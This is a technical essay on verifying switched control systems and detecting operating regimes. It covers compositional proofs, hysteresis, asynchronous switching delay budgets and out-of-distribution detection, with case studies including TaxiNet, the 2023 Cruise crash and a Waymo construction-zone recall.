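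The conditions in the model also have to be right. According to *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems*, rewriting a physical model as a hybrid automaton can be difficult, especially the rules for switching and for resetting variables. A proof about the automaton does not cover a switch that is missing from it.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Computer scientists prove long programs correct by giving each piece a precondition, which must hold when the piece starts, and a postcondition, which the piece guarantees when it finishes. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method to switched systems. Each mode q has a precondition, Pre(q), and a postcondition, Post(q), which are both regions of states. The safety proof has two parts.

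- **Mode safety and progress.** From every state in Pre(q), the system reaches Post(q) in a finite time. It enters no forbidden state on the way, and it does not leave the mode anywhere outside Post(q).
- **Switching safety.** For every permitted switch from q to another mode r, the jump takes every state in Post(q) to a state in Pre(r).

If the system starts in a mode's precondition, the first part guarantees that it safely reaches that mode's postcondition, and the second part guarantees that it is then in the precondition of the next mode. The same argument applies to each later mode, so the system stays safe through any number of switches.

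Each controller's postcondition has to imply the next one's precondition, because a local proof covers only its own starting region. Suppose an autopilot's approach mode always ends with the aircraft within 10 metres of the runway's centreline, but engineers have verified the landing mode only for starts within 5 metres. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers a landing that starts 8 metres off the centreline. The engineers can fix this by tightening the approach, verifying the landing mode over a wider region, or adding a mode that brings the aircraft closer to the centreline before landing.

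Fixing the regions in advance also limits the number of checks. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) instead calculates each stage's starting region from the stages before it. This works well for a drone mission whose order an engineer can choose beforehand, but a proof for one order does not apply to another. If the surroundings determine the order, five modes can form almost 10 million sequences of ten stages, whereas with fixed regions there are only 25 ordered pairs to check.

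### Sequential composition in robotics

Roboticists had used a similar idea since the 1990s. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek programmed a robot arm to bat a ping-pong ball with a flat paddle and bring it to rest at a chosen place. The workspace was divided by a thin beam that the ball could pass over and the arm could pass under, so the robot had to bat the ball across. None of the available controllers could do the whole task alone.

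Burridge and colleagues picture each controller as a funnel. The mouth is the set of states from which the controller can bring the ball to its goal, and the spout is that goal. In the terms used above, the mouth is a precondition and the spout is a postcondition. The designer starts with the controller that achieves the final goal and works backwards, adding controllers whose spouts lie inside the mouths of those already in place. The robot always uses the controller closest to the final goal in this chain whose mouth contains the current state.

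The robot doesn't follow a stored plan, so it can recover from large disturbances. If something knocks the ball into another region, the controller for that region takes over, as long as the ball is still inside one of the funnels.

The guarantee depends on knowing where the funnels are. Burridge and colleagues had no formula for the funnels' boundaries, so they estimated them from experiments and simulations. They considered the simulation conservative because all but one of the starting states that failed on the real robot also failed in simulation, but the simulation wrongly passed that one state. Noise occasionally pushed the ball out of regions it was supposed to stay in. Burridge and colleagues also caution that modelling errors could make the robot cycle among controllers.

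*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) replaces such estimates with proofs. Mandal and colleagues trained neural networks to dock a simulated spacecraft while obeying a speed limit that tightens near the target. Each controller has a second network as its certificate, which works like a Lyapunov function with the added condition that its value is above a fixed threshold in every unsafe state. The researchers verified the innermost controller first, then gave each new controller the task of reaching the region that the previous certificate covered, so the handover condition holds by construction.

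This chain let them verify a much larger area of starting positions. With a 12-hour limit, they verified a single controller for a square 6 metres across in two of five attempts, and for a square 8 metres across in none. A chain of five controllers covered a square 22 metres across, and the fastest runs for its stages took 5.7 hours in total.

### Bumpless transfer

A switch can also disturb the system if the new controller's memory starts at the wrong value. A proportional-integral controller, for example, calculates its command as u = Ke + I, where e is the current error and I is a weighted running total of past errors. Suppose the old controller is holding an aircraft's elevator at 4 degrees when the error is 2 degrees per second, and the new controller has K = 0.5. If the new controller's I starts at zero, the command jumps from 4 degrees to 0.5 × 2 = 1 degree.

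Bumpless transfer prevents this by setting the new controller's memory so that the two outputs match at the switch:

I(new) = u(old) − K(new)e = 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.

The command then starts at 4 degrees and changes continuously from there.

A smooth handover can still be unsafe. If 4 degrees is too much for the new regime, bumpless transfer carries the excessive command across. It also doesn't correct an aircraft that is too fast or too low at the switch. A safety proof therefore has to treat the controller's memory as part of the system's state, include the matching formula in the jump condition, and limit the memory as well as the aircraft's motion in the next mode's precondition.

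*Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem in a small autonomous racing car. One of the car's controllers regulates the distance to the car ahead, and its memory could become corrupt if it kept updating with no car to follow. The system freezes that memory whenever the controller is unsuitable for use. The command can still jump when the controller takes over again, because freezing its memory does not match its output to that of the controller it replaces.

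### A racing car whose regime detector makes mistakes

Ivanov and colleagues tested their method on a computer model of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car drives at up to 2.4 metres per second on a track 1.5 metres wide. The track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car must not hit a wall. Neural networks set the steering ten times a second from 21 laser distance readings, with no direct measurement of the car's position, direction or speed.

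Each kind of segment is a mode with its own assigned controller, but Ivanov and colleagues had to train only two steering networks, one for each angle of right turn. They mirrored these for left turns and reused the 90-degree network on straights. They also trained single networks of three sizes to drive a whole track, but none completed a lap safely, although they acknowledge that a larger network or a different training reward might have worked.

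The regime detector, called a mode predictor in the paper, consists of six more networks. Five are exit detectors, one for each mode. At every reading, the current mode's exit detector estimates whether the car has left that segment. If it signals an exit, the sixth network picks a new mode. If that pick is wrong, the new mode's exit detector should signal an exit at the next reading, which triggers another pick.

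Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because the lasers reach only 5 metres, so a sharp turn whose corner is further away looks exactly like a straight. Ivanov and colleagues therefore prove mode safety for the complete controller, including the predictor and all the steering networks, without assuming that the predictor is correct. The verification program computes which modes the predictor could select from each set of possible states and follows the car under each of the corresponding controllers. The proof therefore also covers the car's path during any mismatch interval. The predictor only has to correct itself early enough for the car to reach the postcondition without a crash.

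A program found suitable regions by simulating many drives and fitting the smallest boxes consistent with the results. All five modes have the same precondition. The car must be 0.75 to 0.83 metres from the left wall and no more than 0.24 metres into the segment, travelling at 2.4 metres per second and pointing within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The postcondition is the corresponding box at the end of the segment. Ivanov and colleagues slightly enlarged the boxes for the turns to allow for approximation errors in the proof.

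Any segment may follow any other, so switching safety has to hold for all 25 ordered pairs. Checking this takes little computation because the car does not move at the instant of the switch. Only the coordinates change, from the end of one segment to the start of the next, so a computer just has to confirm that every corner of one box lies inside another.

Mode safety takes far more work to verify. The verification program calculates a set that contains every state the car could reach. This set always includes some states the car can't reach, and the excess grows as the car moves. To limit the excess, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting box into many small parts and verified each one separately.

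| Part of the proof | Cases | Average hours per case |
|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| Straight, entry | 20 | 0.9 |
| Straight, repeating step | 1 | 0.04 |

The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours of computation, or about 19 days on the 80-core machine if each case used one core and no core was idle. Some cases took more than 60 hours because the calculation splits whenever states within a set lead to different predictions or put different walls in a laser's path. Straights can be any length above a minimum, so the proof for them uses induction. It shows that the car enters a narrow range of positions and directions and then keeps returning to it as it moves forward.

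Much of the verification time comes from the 0.1-second gap between the controller's readings, during which the car can travel 0.24 metres into a new segment. Ivanov and colleagues extended the starting box by 0.25 metres to cover this distance, which raised the number of cases per turn from 20 to 1,000. Without the extension, verifying all four turns took only about 210 hours.

Verifying a controller that works from laser readings also takes a lot of computation. Ivanov and colleagues verified a second version in which the controller receives the car's true position and direction and the mode predictor is always right. That proof took about four hours in total and let the car start anywhere in a strip of the lane 30 centimetres wide, compared with 8 centimetres for the laser version.

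The result is a proof that the simulated car completes any track built from the five kinds of segment without hitting a wall. It covers the predictor's mistakes but not mistakes in the model. In the model, the laser readings follow exactly from the car's position, the throttle is constant, and nothing else is on the track.

### When the perception network is too large to verify

Ivanov and colleagues use geometry to write an equation for each laser reading, but no comparable equation predicts every pixel of a camera image. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) instead use measured error rates in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, so their method gives a probability of failure.

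Their main example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from camera images. Its heading estimates are 91.25% accurate on bright images but only 53.87% on dark ones. The errors on dark images are also skewed to one side. When the aircraft was centred and aligned, TaxiNet reported it as centred but turned to that side 621 times, and was correct only 499 times.

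The analysis has four steps:

1. Divide the distance from the centreline into five bands and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. Add an error state for an aircraft more than 8 metres from the line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it.
2. For each lighting condition, use labelled images to estimate how often TaxiNet gives each answer in each state.
3. Combine these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion to find the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step.
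4. Calculate the outcome of a scenario, which here means 20 steps in one lighting condition. The result is a list b with the probability of error from each starting state, and a table A with the probabilities of finishing in each of the 15 other states.

For two scenarios in a row, the probabilities of error are b₁ + A₁b₂. The second term weights the second scenario's risks by where the first leaves the aircraft, so the calculation includes the handover. The table below gives the worst-case probability of error for two starting conditions, each of which must hold with probability at least 0.9.

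| Lighting | Start centred and aligned | Start within 4.8 metres of the line, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The order of the scenarios matters, especially after a poor start. Relaxing the starting condition adds 0.048 to the risk when the bright scenario comes first and 0.202 when the dark one does. This is probably because the aircraft can correct a bad heading in good light before the dark scenario begins, but if it starts in the dark, it may leave the taxiway before the light improves.

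The pooled figure shows why separate regimes are useful. It assumes that the lighting is random at every step, in proportion to the bright and dark images in the original data. From a good start, the resulting error probability is 0.307, about ten times that for constant bright light and just over half that for constant darkness. An operator who relied on the pooled figure might ban safe daytime operation or underestimate the danger at night.

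Neither study by Watson and colleagues tests a regime detector. The taxiing aircraft uses the same controller in both kinds of light, so it doesn't need a detector. In their other study, a simulated racing car switches controllers depending on the track segment, but they assume perfect mode detection. Even with that assumption, the worst-case error from a good start was 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns. Ivanov and colleagues do include the detector's mistakes in their proof.

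The probabilistic method takes much less computation. A laptop calculated all the single-scenario results for TaxiNet in 80 seconds. But Watson and colleagues advise taking the exact probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the model is so coarse. The model also assumes that TaxiNet's output depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's current state. A shadow that causes errors on ten images in a row would violate this assumption, as would a gradual change such as dusk.

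### How errors add up over many segments

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys whose length and order nobody knows in advance. Let φ be a precondition on the probabilities of the starting states, such as "centred and aligned with a probability of at least 0.9". Suppose that every kind of segment meets two requirements whenever it starts from φ:

- It fails with a probability of at most ε.
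- If it does not fail, φ holds again at the end.

The chance of surviving each segment, given survival so far, is then at least 1 − ε. The chance of surviving k segments is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, which gives

P(failure within k segments) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The segments do not have to be independent, because the limit ε applies to each one whatever happened earlier, provided that φ still holds.

With ε = 1% and k = 50, the bound is 39.5%. Keeping the total below 1% over 50 segments requires each segment to fail no more than about once in 5,000 times. Only ε = 0 gives a useful guarantee for an unlimited number of segments, and Watson and colleagues achieved ε = 0 only for the racing car on straights. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they found a precondition that works with ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% after two scenarios and 97% after ten. These are upper limits, so the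 true risk may be lower.

If a segment does not preserve φ, the formula no longer applies, and the real risk can exceed the bound it gives. For example, a segment that starts in a good state might fail 1% of the time, end in another good state 89% of the time, and end in a bad state 10% of the time. If the next segment fails 1% of the time from a good state and 50% of the time from a bad one, the risk over both segments is 1% + 0.89 × 1% + 0.10 × 50%, or 6.9%. The formula with ε = 1% would give 2.0%.

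One remedy is to drop the precondition and set ε to the failure rate from the worst possible state. This is always valid, but in the example it raises ε to 50% and the bound for two segments to 75%. Watson and colleagues instead look for a weaker precondition that the segments preserve. They pick a value of ε, define φ as "the next segment fails with a probability of at most ε", and check whether φ still holds after a segment. If it does not, they raise ε and try again. For TaxiNet in the dark, the check failed at values of ε from 0.27 to 0.30, because an aircraft could complete one segment without failing but finish in a position where the next segment's failure probability exceeded ε.

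In the imaginary example, suppose also that a segment starting from a bad state ends in a good one 40% of the time and a bad one 10%. The segments then preserve the precondition "the chance of a bad start is at most 10.7%", with ε = 6.2%. The rule applies again, but the bound for 50 segments rises from 39.5% to 96%.

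## What happens when the wrong regime is detected?

When a regime detector makes a mistake, the system runs for a time under a controller that nobody verified for the actual conditions. Ivanov and colleagues could prove that their simulated car survives every such mismatch because they had a complete model of the car, the track and the laser readings. With a less detailed model, engineers can at least calculate how long a mismatch may last before stability is no longer guaranteed. The actual duration depends on how the detector works and how cautiously it switches.

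### How machines detect their regime

The simplest detector compares a measurement with a threshold. For example, an autopilot might change controllers when the measured airspeed passes 150 metres per second. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) analyses a supervisor that switches when the size of a measured output leaves the current band. The supervisor can move only one band up or down at a time.

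Thresholds work only if a sensor measures the quantity that defines the regime. An aircraft may have no instrument that measures how much of a control surface is missing, so the autopilot has to infer the damage from how the aircraft responds. *Control Using Logic-Based Switching* (Morse, 1995) explains how a supervisor can make this kind of inference with a bank of models like the one in Hespanha and Morse's hysteresis scheme. The supervisor uses the controller whose model has recently made the smallest prediction errors.

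Suppose the autopilot moves the elevator by 1 degree. A model of the healthy aircraft predicts a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second, and a model of a damaged aircraft that has lost 80% of the elevator's effect predicts 0.4. If the gyroscope measures 0.5, the squared errors are 2.25 and 0.01, so the supervisor selects the controller for the damaged aircraft. But if the elevator stays at neutral, both models predict the same motion and the supervisor cannot distinguish between them.

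Morse separates the decision of when to switch from the decision of which controller to use next. Some supervisors decide only when to switch and try the controllers in a fixed order. They need very little knowledge of the plant, but Morse does not expect them to perform well when there are many candidate controllers. A supervisor that compares models can make both decisions from current data.

Surprisingly, such a supervisor can keep a system stable without ever identifying the true regime. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, outline the proof:

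- At least one model is close to the real plant, so its prediction errors are small.
- The switching rule keeps the errors of the model in use below a fixed multiple of the smallest errors.
- Each controller is designed so that, if its own model predicts well, the plant's state also stays small.
- The supervisor does not switch so often that it destroys this last property.

The supervisor may therefore use the "wrong" model indefinitely, as long as that model predicts how the plant responds to the commands it actually receives. The second and fourth conditions are in tension, because following the smallest error closely requires frequent switching. The first condition fails if the plant is outside every regime, even though one of the models will still have the lowest score.

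Hespanha and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation with 42 candidate models. The control input had the opposite effect in half of the models, so a controller designed for the wrong half would push the system away from its target. The true parameters changed over time and differed from those of the nearest candidate by up to 1%.

A learned classifier is a third type of detector. Engineers train it on sensor readings labelled with the correct regime, as Ivanov and colleagues did with their mode predictor. It can handle readings too complicated for a threshold, such as camera images. However, it has no built-in check on its output, whereas a bank of models compares every prediction with what the plant does next.

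### Wrong, late or too often

A detector can choose the wrong regime, choose the right one too late, or switch back and forth near a boundary. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives an example of the first fault, in which a disturbance at the plant's output triggers a switch to a controller that performs poorly.

A supervisor that compares models reacts with a delay because it has to collect enough errors to tell the models apart, and its estimates need time to settle. The guarantees in *A Mode-wise Adaptive Observer for Autonomous Switched Nonlinear Systems* (2026) hold only if each regime lasts a minimum time. Communication can add to the delay. *Realizing asynchronous finite-time robust tracking control of switched flight vehicles* models a vehicle whose controller always switches later than the vehicle's mode does because some data packets never arrive.

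Rapid switching happens when the system stays close to a boundary. Suppose an autopilot switches controllers at 150 metres per second and its airspeed readings are off by up to 2 metres per second either way. An aircraft flying steadily at 150 may then switch at almost every reading. As the two-matrix example showed, fast switching can destabilize a system even when each controller is stable.

Hysteresis prevents this fault by using different thresholds for entering and leaving a regime. The autopilot might switch to the high-speed controller at a reading of 153 metres per second and back to the low-speed one at 147. At a steady speed the readings vary by at most 4 metres per second, less than the gap of 6, so they can cause at most one switch. But hysteresis also delays the switch when the aircraft changes speed. An aircraft accelerating at 2 metres per second squared takes 1.5 seconds to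 get from 150 to 153, and sensor errors can make the delay anything from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Doubling the gap doubles the delay without sensor errors to 3 seconds.

The same trade-off exists when a supervisor compares models. In the rule from the earlier discussion of dwell time, the supervisor switches only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, prove a limit on the number of switches N. If old errors fade from the scores at rate a, their result for an interval of t seconds becomes

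N ≤ 1 + m + m(at + ln(s₁/s₀))/ln(1 + h),

where m is the number of models, and s₀ and s₁ are the lowest scores at the start and end of the interval.

A simple case shows how much delay a larger h adds in exchange for fewer switches. Suppose there are two models, and the wrong one's squared errors are R times the right one's. Each score has settled at its long-run level before the regime changes, and then the two models swap roles. If we write out how the old errors fade and the new ones build up, the supervisor switches after

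(1/a) ln[(2 + h)(R − 1)/(R − 1 − h)] seconds.

The table uses a = 2 per second and R = 100, and assumes that the lowest score is the same at the start and end of the interval.

| h | Most switches possible in 10 seconds | Detection delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 422 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.82 |

The formula also shows that hysteresis can prevent a switch entirely instead of only delaying it. If the wrong model's squared errors are only four times the right model's, a supervisor with h = 3 never changes controllers. *Adaptive Control* describes more generally how a supervisor with hysteresis responds rapidly to large errors but does not switch to a better controller if the improvement is too small. Failing to switch is harmless if the two regimes are so alike that either controller suits both, but similar predictions do not guarantee that.

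Hespanha and colleagues extended the rule to plants whose unknown parameters can take any value in a continuous range. They divide the range into a finite number of subsets, each small enough for a single controller, and apply hysteresis to the best score in each subset. The supervisor then only has to find the right subset, because that subset's controller works despite the remaining uncertainty.

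### How long the wrong controller can stay in use

Suppose that the regime changes every T seconds and that the correct controller takes over δ seconds after each change. Let V be the Lyapunov function for the current regime. Three things affect V between one change and the next:

- At the change, V can rise by a factor of up to μ, because a different Lyapunov function applies.
- For δ seconds, the wrong controller lets V grow at a rate of up to β, which multiplies it by at most e^(βδ).
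- For the remaining T − δ seconds, the correct controller shrinks V at a rate of at least λ, which multiplies it by at most e^(−λ(T − δ)).

The system is stable if the product of the three factors is less than 1:

μ e^(βδ) e^(−λ(T − δ)) < 1.

Taking logarithms and solving for δ gives the delay budget:

δ < (λT − ln μ)/(λ + β).

The two-matrix example had λ = 2 per second and μ = 10 (this λ is 2λ₀ in the dwell-time formula). If we add a growth rate of β = 4 and a regime change every T = 3 seconds, the limit on the delay is (6 − 2.30)/6, or 0.62 seconds. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, V falls by at least 9% per cycle. With 0.7 seconds, it can grow by 65% per cycle, or about 150-fold after ten regime changes. In the table above, the supervisors with h = 0.1 and h = 1 stay within this limit, but the one with h = 3 does not.

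The allowed delay shrinks quickly as regimes change more often. It is 0.28 seconds at T = 2 and zero at T = 1.15, the dwell time found earlier for switching without delay. Even when regimes last very long, the wrong controller can be in use for at most λ/(λ + β) of the time, or one third in this example.

Control theorists call this problem asynchronous switching. *Asynchronously switched control of switched linear systems with average dwell time* (2010) derives the minimum average time between switches from the growth rate, the decay rate and the longest delay. *Asynchronous Stabilization for Two Classes of Stochastic Switching Systems* gives a version for systems that move in discrete steps and change partly at random. Solving its condition for the delay gives the budget above, with rates per step instead of per second. *Tracking Consensus for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems Under Asynchronous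 Switching and Undirected Topology* applies a similar condition to groups of agents whose communication links change. Its minimum time between switches also has one term for the longest mismatch and another for ln μ.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A novel Lyapunov function for a non-weighted L2 gain*, remove the jump factor μ by keeping the old Lyapunov function until the new controller takes over and requiring that V not rise at that moment. The budget becomes λT/(λ + β), which is 1 second with the same numbers. But λ may have to be lower, because the weights in V increase for a time after the correct controller takes over, and the controller has to shrink V despite this. A lower λ could offset part of the benefit of removing μ.

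All of these results require an estimate of how badly each controller behaves in every regime it wasn't verified for. Ten regimes with one controller each have 90 such pairings, and verifying each controller only in its own regime covers none of them. Some pairings may be harmless, in which case β is negative and the budget is larger.

In the elevator example, leaving the low-speed controller on as the aircraft accelerates is dangerous because its high gain causes growing oscillations above about 177 metres per second. Using the high-speed controller at low speed only makes the response sluggish. The switch can therefore come a few seconds after the aircraft passes 150 metres per second, as long as it happens well before 177. When one error is this much more dangerous than the other, engineers can place both hysteresis thresholds on the safe side of the dangerous speed.

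A dwell-time timer can do harm by holding the wrong controller in place. Suppose a gust triggers a false switch and the timer then blocks any further switch for 1.15 seconds. At the same rates as before, with β = 4, V can grow about 100-fold before the timer runs out, and the correct controller may need another 2.3 seconds to bring V back to its earlier value.

A system can be unsafe even when the delay is within the budget. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, V can grow to 110 times its earlier value before the correct controller takes over, and this may take the system into a forbidden state.

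### A learned monitor for each mode

*LEMCA* (Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman, 2026) uses mode switching to save energy and computation in simulated robots. A robot that runs its best sensors all the time wastes resources in the easy parts of a task. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes programs that divide the task into modes, assign sensors to each mode and specify when to switch. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that use the least energy and computation while meeting a performance target.

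The switching rules in these programs can use information that the robot lacks, such as the exact angle of a pole it is balancing. In most of the tasks, the method replaces the rules with learned monitors in three stages:

1. Train the controllers by reinforcement learning while the exact rules decide when to switch.
2. Train a monitor for each mode to imitate those decisions using only that mode's sensors.
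3. Freeze the monitors and retrain the controllers with the monitors in charge of switching.

The third stage lets the controllers adapt to the monitors' mistakes. But it also changes the controllers, so any verification done after the first stage would no longer apply.

In most settings, the switching designs cost at least 20% less than comparable designs with a single fixed configuration. The saving was about tenfold in a task where a robot steers around moving obstacles. However, that task used no learned monitors, so its larger saving is not evidence that monitors can learn to switch well. Its switching rules worked directly on noisy radar readings, with a low-cost "cruise" mode, an "alert" mode for nearby obstacles and a "panic" mode for imminent danger.

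The monitor in each mode uses the same sensors as the controller, which limits what it can detect. In a task where a cup on a robot has to catch a ball on a string, the best design turns off all sensors after the catch, so the monitor would have no measurement of the ball if it then fell out. Krishna and colleagues list the shared sensors as a limitation and suggest using separate ones for the monitor and the controller. Using sensors less often can also delay detection. The slowest setting allowed in the navigation task scans for obstacles once a second, and the robot can travel 5 metres in that time.

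They also ignore the overhead of switching and warn that unreliable training can skew the search. For designs with learned monitors, they keep the best of two or three training runs, so the results come from runs that went well. The performance targets were far below what a safety case would need. In navigation, the robot had to reach its goal in at least 80% of trials. Its collision rate had to stay below a set limit in nine trials out of ten, and that limit ranged from 2 to 3.3 collisions per 100 time steps.

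### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

A wrong detection by a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, led to a severe injury in San Francisco in 2023. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and ran over her.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a single part of its cars' software, the Collision Detection Subsystem, detected collisions and chose how the car responded. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case the software classified the impact as a lateral collision and commanded the car to pull over while the pedestrian was underneath it.

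Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.0 | The car stops tracking the pedestrian reliably |
| −0.3 | It correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
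| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Several detection errors contributed. The car lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, partly because its own body blocked the view of its laser sensors. It then misjudged where the impact had occurred. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Koopman notes that the external investigators found no hardware or software fault; the system as built could not recognise this situation.

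The choice of response was a separate error. The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. The software had also braked for an unidentified obstacle that might be a person, so there was reason for caution even without a correct classification. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until everyone nearby has been located, including anyone who may be underneath it.

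Fixing either error might have kept the car still, but the response is easier to fix. Recognising a person under a car is hard, whereas waiting for a remote operator requires only that the car detect a collision. A stationary car does block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets, may have influenced the design. But dragging a person is far worse. If we judge it to be 10,000 times as bad as briefly blocking a lane, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000.

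A different detector stopped the car. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and four seconds after the car had started to pull over, the detector reacted to the abnormal motion. It did not need to identify the cause, so it did not depend on the classification that had failed. Koopman reports that without this detector the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the Collision Detection Subsystem. With the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. Cruise did not explain in the filing whether the update improved detection or changed how the car responds to an uncertain detection.

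Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing can hardly measure a fault that rare. To show with 95% confidence that such a collision happens less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one. Cruise instead searched its past driving data and ran simulations, but only after the collision had shown its engineers what to look for.

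The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) gives two reasons: the recall was meant to fix the cars' behaviour after a collision, and Cruise no longer had any driverless cars on public roads.

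## What should happen when no verified regime applies?

A switched system needs a way to detect when conditions match none of the verified regimes and a safe action to take when that happens, but an ordinary switching rule provides neither.

### Why a detector picks a regime that does not fit

When a supervisor compares models, one of them always has the smallest error, however large that error is. In the earlier elevator example, the models of the healthy and the damaged aircraft predict pitch rates of 2 and 0.4 degrees per second. Suppose a mechanic has connected the elevator cables the wrong way round, so the gyroscope measures −2. The squared errors are 16 and 5.76, and the supervisor selects the controller for the damaged aircraft. To make up for the lost effect, that controller moves the elevator about five times as far as the controller for the healthy aircraft would, so it pushes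 the nose the wrong way about five times as hard.

A learned classifier has a similar problem. It usually gives each regime a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first regime a probability of 94%, and so do scores of −6, −9 and −10. A high top probability therefore doesn't show that the chosen regime fits, though a low one can indicate that two known regimes have similar scores.

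### Detecting that nothing fits

The simplest remedy is to add an explicit "none of these" outcome. A supervisor that compares models can return it whenever every model's error exceeds a threshold. If the gyroscope's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, a threshold of 0.09 on the squared error corresponds to three standard deviations. The reversed elevator produces a squared error of 5.76, far above that threshold.

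Even the right model's error will exceed this threshold on about 0.27% of readings, which at ten readings a second means a false alarm about every 37 seconds. Requiring three such readings in a row reduces false alarms to about one every two months and adds only 0.2 seconds of delay. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't if ice blocks a sensor for a minute.

Engineers can give a classifier an extra "none of these" class and train it on examples from outside the known regimes. It then recognises unfamiliar conditions that resemble those examples, but the engineers have to guess which examples to collect. A novelty detector avoids that guess because it is trained only on familiar inputs and flags anything sufficiently different from them.

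There is a limit to how well any novelty detector can work. Let α be its false-alarm rate under familiar conditions. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that familiar and unfamiliar conditions give to any set of readings. The readings that trigger an alarm are one such set, so

detection rate ≤ α + D.

If D is 0.1 and the engineers allow a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 11% of unfamiliar readings. More data can help only if the two conditions produce different data. While the elevator is neutral, an aircraft with crossed cables produces the same readings as a healthy one, so D is zero.

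A designer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar conditions will be also has no neutral definition of "unusual". If a system flags the least likely readings, which ones it flags depends on the quantity used to describe them. Suppose a vehicle's speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, so no speed is more unusual than another. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the same data are spread most thinly over the highest energies. A rule that flags the 5% of readings with the least likely energies would flag every speed above 9.5 metres per second.

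Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input, although some methods can succeed under narrower assumptions. Engineers therefore have to decide which kinds of novelty matter. An unusually coloured truck may be new to a driverless car's cameras but harmless, while thin ice may be dangerous but look like a wet road.

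### Declaring where a system may operate

Engineers can also decide in advance under which conditions a system may run. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work properly. California's regulations for driverless cars list geographic area, type of road, speed and weather among the conditions that can define it.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026) describes the operating domain that California approved for the company's driverless taxis in November 2025. The domain includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and times of day, and in all rain and fog. It excludes roads where snow or ice has accumulated widely. Waymo designs its cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if they encounter anything outside the domain, which can involve finding a safe place to pull over.

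A declared domain specifies what engineers and regulators should verify, but the car still has to detect when it is leaving that domain. It can detect the edge of its service area with a map and a position sensor. Detecting accumulated ice is a harder regime-detection problem. The domain's categories can also be too broad. For example, Waymo's domain lists freeways but doesn't separately list freeway lanes closed for construction.

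### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes 13 cars that drove into freeway construction zones. Six passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April. The other seven drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo attributes the May cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better detection would fix the first fault but not necessarily the second, because a car might recognise the zone and enter it anyway.

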